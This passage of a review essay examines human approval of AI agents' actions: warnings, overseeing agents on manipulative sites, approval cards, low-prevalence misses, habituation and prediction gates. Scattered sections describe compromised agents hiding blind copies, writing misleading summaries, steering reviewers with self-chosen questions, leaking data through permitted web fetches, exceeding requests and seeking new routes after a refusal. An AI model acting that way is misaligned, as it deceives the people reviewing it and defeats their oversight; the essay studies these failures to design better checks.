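| Interactive alert | A dialog that stopped the work when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

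The share of people who could also correctly describe what had gone wrong rose from 2.7 per cent with the static notice to 17.2 per cent with the interactive alert. Only 24 per cent of the people who received the static notice said they had noticed it.

Every task involved manipulation, so the study has no false refusal rate or similar measure. People may have noticed more partly because they were readier to call any output odd. Correct descriptions are better evidence of detection, because people couldn't work out what had happened from general suspicion alone. But the alert also appeared at the right moment, and a real product would need software that could recognise suspicious output without stopping people over harmless work. The sizes of the three groups are also unclear, because Li and colleagues give them as about 100 each in their method and as 183, 60 and 60 in their results.

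Even with the alert, three quarters of the responses reported nothing unusual. People who had rated themselves good at spotting problems with AI noticed no more than the rest.

Technical expertise didn't help either. People with advanced computing skills noticed problems slightly less often than others under all three warnings, by three or four percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but trust how it works without checking, though differences this small could be due to chance. But in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent. Expertise may help most when the evidence of a problem is in the expert's own field.

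### Easy checks and misplaced trust

The interactive alert helped much more in some tasks than in others:

| Task | Noticed with the static notice | Noticed with the interactive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Trip planning | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A person who stops to look at a letter or a search result can quickly see that something is odd. Checking a travel comparison or a series of emails means comparing many details, and a person who has just dismissed an alert may guess instead. On this account, an alert gives people a reason to check but doesn't make checking easier.

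The explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the effort separately, and the tasks differed in other ways. In the email task, for instance, the agent also removed traces of what it had done, so there was less to find. If the results tables give the right group size, only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, so 15 per cent is three people.

Some people who missed the problem trusted AI more afterwards, and they reported a marked rise in trust more often after the reminder or the alert than after the static notice. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These people seem to have taken the warning as a sign of a careful system that would protect them. The fraud victims who read a bank's warning as proof that they had acted correctly made a similar mistake. People who missed the problem also rated the experience as more pleasant when the warning was more intrusive,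 with average scores of 4.1, 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5. People who noticed a problem gave about 3.9 whichever warning they had.

Sorting could explain part of this pattern. People who noticed a problem had started with less trust in AI on average. If a better warning helps more of these sceptics notice a problem, the people who still miss it will be more trusting on average, even if the warning changed nobody's trust. The participants' comments suggest that sorting isn't the whole explanation.

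### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people watching an agent work. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a consent box ticked in advance or a false claim that an offer was about to end. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks on their own and oversaw recorded runs of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and another showed its actions. Participants could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task to object.

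People overseeing the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Yet when asked whether they had noticed any manipulation, overseers answered "no" 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for people working alone. In *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, a university news article about the study, Tran reports that overseers fell for the manipulations more often, but the published rates contradict this.

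The seven-point gap could be chance, since each condition had at most 176 answers. Participants' comments give some support to the idea that attention narrowed to the agent's path. One said of the products the agent hadn't picked, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the two panels, and 13 said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. The researchers describe this as a heavy mental load, but they didn't use a workload scale, so the study can't show how much harder overseeing was than doing the task.

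The agent may account for much of the improvement. In an earlier test without a person, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Overseers avoided the manipulation at least 90 per cent of the time in those 11 tasks, but only about 54 per cent of the time on average in the other five. That was better than the 33 per cent they managed alone. Still, those five tasks most resemble an approval prompt, and people let the manipulation through in nearly half the cases.

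Watching more would not necessarily have helped. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen et al., 2026) concludes that oversight depends on bringing decisive moments to people's attention in time for them to act, and that greater involvement alone doesn't achieve this. Operator did stop at decisive moments, but the person still had to see what was wrong.

### A tidy summary as a sign of safety

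Suppose an approval card for the email with report.csv shows green ticks beside the recipient, the file type and the file size. All three ticks are correct, but no software has checked whether the file contains raw invoice rows. The finance manager may still take the ticks to mean that the email is safe to send.

One remedy is to show what nobody has checked, with a line such as "File contents: not checked". Dissanayake and colleagues propose that systems explain what a passed check establishes and which requirements remain untested. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing a coding agent's plans, notes that a list of steps shows what the agent intends to do but not which steps rest on guesses. It adds that a developer who approves the list may not have understood it.

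Admitting gaps may not be enough to prevent overconfidence. The display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study listed the agent's assumptions and marked unknown requirements with a question mark, yet people still became more confident in wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues' consequence display, by contrast, slightly improved the match between confidence and accuracy. The studies differ too much for a firm comparison, but a likely reason is that the first display repeated the agent's claims, while the second showed facts from a trusted record. A designer could therefore reserve ticks for facts that trusted software has verified, and show the agent's claims as plain text under the agent's name.

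## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Aviation, hospitals, maintenance and banking use fixed formats to get certain facts to the person who needs them. The table compares these four fields with the two settings where researchers counted how often people approved an agent's harmful requests.

| Case | Is the sender honest? | Who fills in the message? | Is the set of actions closed? | How often was something wrong? | Does the receiver repeat it? | What did researchers measure? |
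|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation radio | Yes | The controller | Mostly | In about 1 readback in 100 or fewer, in most studies | Yes, and the controller checks | Wrong readbacks and corrections |
| Patient handovers | Yes, but may forget things | The outgoing doctor or nurse | No | 24.5 medical errors per 100 admissions before I-PASS | Yes, in their own words | Completeness, errors and harm |
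| Maintenance instructions | Yes | A technical writer | No | Nobody planted errors | No | Comprehension |
| Payment confirmations | Not if malware controls the computer | The bank's software | Yes | In 1 transfer in 2 or 1 in 5, in experiments | Some methods make people copy a code, but not the payment details | Missed changes |
| Coding agents' command prompts | Not always | Software copies the command; the agent writes the description | No | Once per session in Anthropic's study; in about 1 command in 3 in the game | No | Misses; false refusals only in the game |
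| Four approval displays | Not always | Depends on the display | Only within the test's scenarios | In 1 request in 2 | No | Misses, false refusals, comprehension and time |

A format helped most clearly in handovers, where honest doctors forget to mention things. Payment confirmations are the only older case in which an attacker may control the sender, and most people in Haupert's experiment missed a swapped account number. An agent's request can go wrong through either an honest omission or an attack.

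### The aviation comparison

The argument for giving agents a standard phraseology relies on three features of aviation radio: pilots and controllers share a goal, have learned the same vocabulary, and need only a small set of messages.

The comparison is weakest in assuming that both parties share a goal. Even at Tenerife, the captain who took off without clearance was not trying to mislead the tower. A compromised agent can choose a false prescribed phrase, which will sound as authoritative as a true one. An approval card prevents this, but the agent's own text can undo the benefit. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who believes the agent's text whenever the screen shows any. A trusted card gave this reviewer no protection unless the system removed the agent's explanation. Real reviewers are presumably less gullible, so the simulation shows the worst case.

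The vocabulary is a smaller obstacle, because software can do the writing and the reviewer only has to read. But reviewers still have to learn what the standard wording means. Android phones once showed a list of standard permissions before installing an app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that 17 per cent of participants paid attention to this list, both in a survey of 308 users and in a laboratory study of 25. Only 3 per cent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Unlike pilots, who learn what "cleared" covers before they fly, these users had not been taught what they were agreeing to.

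The third feature, a small set of messages, depends on what the agent can do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, or every way it might fail, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Shell commands are the clearest example of actions that can't all be listed. Aviation's set of messages is much closer to being closed, though not completely closed.

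Many agents don't need a shell. An office assistant, for example, may have only tools that send email, change a calendar, share a document or make a payment. For each tool, a designer can list the effects and write a card showing who receives what, who gains access, or how much money goes where. The format then needs to cover only a few dozen effects, fewer than the 300 or so patterns of American air traffic phraseology.

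This reply works for single actions if the designer classifies each tool correctly. Kodathala and colleagues also built an approval system of their own and tested it in a simulated Slack workspace. The attacks that still succeeded used requests to fetch web pages, which the system's policy allowed without approval. Fetching a page looks like reading, but the requested web address can carry private data to an outsider.

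A list of effects also can't show a harmful combination of actions, such as the one that put raw invoice rows in report.csv, unless software tracks how earlier actions contributed to the present one. It doesn't show the reviewer whether anyone wanted the effects, either. Several software practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that agents had done more than they were asked while staying inside the workspace they had been given, and an accurate card could have listed every one of those actions.

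An agent's statement of what it is about to do is more like a pilot's readback than a controller's clearance. The user compares the statement with their instruction, as a controller does with a readback. Controllers sometimes miss a wrong readback, even though they only have to compare a few words with an instruction they gave seconds earlier in the same vocabulary. The finance manager's task is harder because the instruction "send the report to the auditor" contains neither a file name nor an address.

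### One harmful request in a thousand

Wrong readbacks are rare, and harmful requests from agents may be much rarer. In the experiment with four displays, half the requests were harmful, and Hossain and colleagues warn that real use will look different. Suppose that only one request in 1,000 is harmful and that reviewers keep the approval rates they had in the experiment:

| Per 1,000 requests | Short description | Consequence display |
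|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Harmless requests refused | 83 | 142 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 0.54% | 0.53% |
| Reviewing time, at the median per request | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |

With either display, only about one refusal in 187 would stop something harmful. Reviewers using the consequence display would catch more harmful requests, but they would also refuse proportionally more harmless ones. For half of their refusals to be right, they would have to refuse only about one harmless request in 1,300, instead of one in seven.

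Compared with the short description, each additional harmful request caught would come with about 190 more false refusals and 15 more hours of reviewing. That could be worthwhile for requests to send out a company's accounts but wasteful for requests to rename files.

Besides causing delay, false refusals can give the reviewer more requests to judge. Salerno and colleagues note that agents look for another way to do a task after someone denies them permission. A refusal can therefore lead to another request.

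Reducing the number of harmless prompts would help more than either display. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code shows 84 per cent fewer prompts when commands can run without approval inside a sandbox, which is isolated from the rest of the computer. If the same share of these 1,000 requests no longer needed approval, but the harmful one still did, reviewers would see 160 requests. With the consequence display, they would refuse about 23 harmless requests instead of 142, and about 3 per cent of their refusals would be correct. This benefit depends on the harmful request never running in the sandbox without a prompt.

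### How people search for rare targets

Reviewers probably wouldn't keep the experiment's rates. Someone who refused 142 harmless requests to stop one harmful request would soon become readier to approve.

Psychologists have studied this change in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and that the effect has proved hard to reduce.

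*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people leaned much more towards answering "absent", by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity, d′, did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be too high. Few studies used targets rarer than one in 100.

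For a reviewer, approving a request corresponds to answering "absent". Suppose that reviewers keep the d′ they had in the four-display experiment but refuse only 3 per cent of harmless requests, roughly the share of command prompts that Claude Code's users refuse:

| Per 1,000 requests, one harmful | Short description | Consequence display |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.26 | 1.77 |
| Chance of refusing the harmful request | 27% | 46% |
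| Harmless requests refused | 30 | 30 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 0.9% | 1.5% |

False refusals would fall steeply, but reviewers with the consequence display would miss the harmful request more than half the time. The better display now also gives a higher share of refusals that are correct, because both groups refuse the same number of harmless requests. These figures depend on the experiment's uncertain d′ values.

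Feedback could make the shift larger or smaller. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Reviewers of agents seldom get feedback this complete. They quickly learn about a false refusal, because the work stops, but may never learn that they approved a leak. This imbalance would probably push them further towards approval.

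The opposite can also happen. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and, as one category became rarer, began to count borderline items as part of it. A reviewer who sees no clear attacks for weeks might similarly start to treat slightly unusual requests as suspicious. In visual search, withholding feedback has tended to weaken the usual shift without reversing it.

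Some misses may result more from inattention than from the reviewer's threshold. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. With an approval prompt, such a miss would be a reading failure, and adding a decisive fact to the display wouldn't help a reviewer who wasn't looking at it.

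One possible remedy is to make threats seem less rare. Caruso and colleagues describe work in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets in the longer stretches that followed. An approval system could mix in mock harmful requests and tell the reviewer immediately if they approve one. Since the bursts biased people toward reporting targets, this would probably cause more false refusals as well as fewer misses. The mock requests would also give the reviewer more prompts to handle.

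### Habituation to a familiar format

A fixed format makes prompts look alike, and people may stop reading what looks familiar. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. They seemed to respond to the type of dialog rather than its content. Polite wording, and buttons that made it clear the choice was voluntary, lowered the rate of consent.

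Research on printed and on-screen warnings offers support both for and against using a standard design. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) cites one study in which warnings that followed an American design standard worked better than others, and another, by Kim and Wogalter, in which people became habituated after seeing the same design repeatedly. A new design made people more alert, but the habituation returned when they saw the old design again. A standard approval card could therefore work well at first but less well after many prompts.

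People heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded what users did after more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Depending on the browser, users continued past 9 to 23 per cent of warnings about malicious software or phishing sites, which try to trick people into giving away passwords. For SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity, the figures were 33 per cent in Firefox and 70.2 per cent in Chrome.

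False alarms may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of warning. The malicious-site warnings were almost always right, but an honest site could easily set off an SSL warning if it was badly configured. An agent that asks about every action is more like the SSL warnings, since nearly all of its prompts concern harmless work. The success of the malicious-site warnings is a reason to save prompts for when something is probably wrong.

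Among Chrome's SSL warnings, the most common error was also the one people dismissed most often and fastest:

| Error | Share of SSL warnings | Users continued | Time by which about half had clicked through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer of the site's certificate | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 s |
| Certificate for a different site name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 s |
| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 s |

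Akhawe and Felt take the times as a sign of warning fatigue. But the errors differ in kind as well as frequency. An expired certificate, for example, may surprise people because the site used to work. The gap between the browsers also has several possible causes. One is that Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit.

People clicked "Help me understand" for more detail in only 1.6 per cent of Chrome's SSL warnings. If an approval card put a decisive fact behind a similar link, most reviewers would presumably miss it.

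The newest evidence concerns people who review code written by agents, a slower task than approving a command. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten proposed changes from coding agents. Approval rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. When Yu and colleagues pooled the reviews and ordered them by the reviewer's experience, approval rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth to 42.4 per cent in the last, while the average number of comments on the code fell by 22 per cent. The comparison of halves is safer, because the people who did the most reviews may dominate the last tenth.

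Growing leniency doesn't seem to explain the rise, since approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months. The proposed changes didn't get smaller either. Better code might explain it, because all four of the main agents received updates during the period and Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would have kept inspecting as closely, so the fall in comments points to habituation. That argument is weak, because better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their participants' accounts that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of growing trust. A product that stops asking after a long run of approvals may therefore do so when the user's trust hasn't grown.

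### Readback by the reviewer

In a readback, a pilot has to repeat the controller's instruction, not just acknowledge it. An approval system could similarly make the reviewer restate or predict what the action will do before the "approve" button works. The closest experimental evidence comes from dialog boxes that force people to interact with the field that should determine their decision.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested several such designs in 2013. In one experiment, people who thought they were evaluating online games saw what looked like a request to install software from Microsoft, though for some the publisher's name was "Miicr0s0ft". One design made people retype the name, with pasting switched off, and another made them drag the mouse across it. Other designs delayed the button or revealed the name gradually. The researchers' preferred designs cut the share of people who chose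 the less safe option by up to half.

In another experiment, participants dismissed the same dialog many times before an important message appeared in a field that had not mattered until then. Those whose dialog made them wait or do something before they could continue were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with an ordinary dialog.

A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups that had seen the dialog only a few times, to measure habituation directly. With more repetition, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third for an ordinary dialog, but did not fall for the two designs that made people interact with the changed text. This is the strongest evidence that a prompt can stay effective when people see it often, but it comes from a single session with an artificial dialog, not from months of work.

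Retyping a field makes people look at it, but they still have to judge whether it is right. The finance manager could copy out the stranger's address letter by letter and assume that it belonged to the auditor's archive. Asking for a prediction tests more, because it compares what the manager expects with what the tool call contains. For example, the screen could show the question "How many addresses will receive this email?" before it shows the tool call. If the manager enters 1 and a program counts two addresses in the call, the mismatch exposes the blind copy. An answer of a fixed type, such as a number, makes this comparison simple. If the manager answered in a sentence, a language model would probably have to do the comparing, and it could make mistakes.

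Like readback in aviation, prediction can't catch a harmful action that the reviewer expects, because it only catches differences between what the reviewer expects and what the agent will do. For example, if the manager predicts that report.csv will go to the auditor, the prediction matches the tool call, and the raw invoice rows go out anyway.

Rita Sabri, a cybersecurity educator, designed a pilot study of prediction for DEF CON 34, a hacker conference. Sabri, in *Stop Pressing 1*, compares three kinds of prompt in high school computer science classes:

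- an ordinary confirmation;
- a "prediction gate", where the student types in plain language what the agent is about to do;
- questions about the action that the agent itself generates.

The agent's planted misbehaviour includes changed parameters, substituted actions, undisclosed side effects, misleading summaries and swapped software packages. Sabri compares students' predictions with what the agent does, not with its description, and records how often students catch misbehaviour and how often they object to clean requests. The design could therefore show whether students judge requests better or just object more often. The published abstracts report no results.

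The third kind of prompt also tests whether a compromised agent can exploit the check. An agent that wants to hide a blind copy could ask, "Is the main recipient the auditor?" The manager would answer correctly and feel they had verified the email. To prevent this, trusted software would have to choose the questions.

Forcing people to think can annoy them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The most effective measures were often the most frustrating. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected retyping to be "quite annoying" and thought it might suit cases where a mistake would be especially serious. Sabri also acknowledges, in a talk abstract, that questions before approval can add friction without a meaningful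 benefit.

Reviewers may also learn to satisfy the check without thinking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes mechanical gates, which block an action until some condition holds, from attentional ones, which rely on a person. A readback box is only partly mechanical. Software can require an answer, but if it accepts any text, a tired reviewer can type "ok" every time. Checking the answer against the tool call would prevent this for facts such as the number of recipients, but not for judgments such as whether the email is appropriate.

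The time that readbacks add depends mostly on how many requests need one. At 40 words a minute, typing a ten-word prediction takes 15 seconds, almost as long as the median decision with the short description. Over 1,000 requests, that would add more than four hours of typing. Hossain and colleagues' monitor was uncertain about only 2 of 120 harmless requests. At that rate, if people reviewed only the uncertain cases, about 17 of the 1,000 requests would need a prediction, and the typing would take about four minutes.
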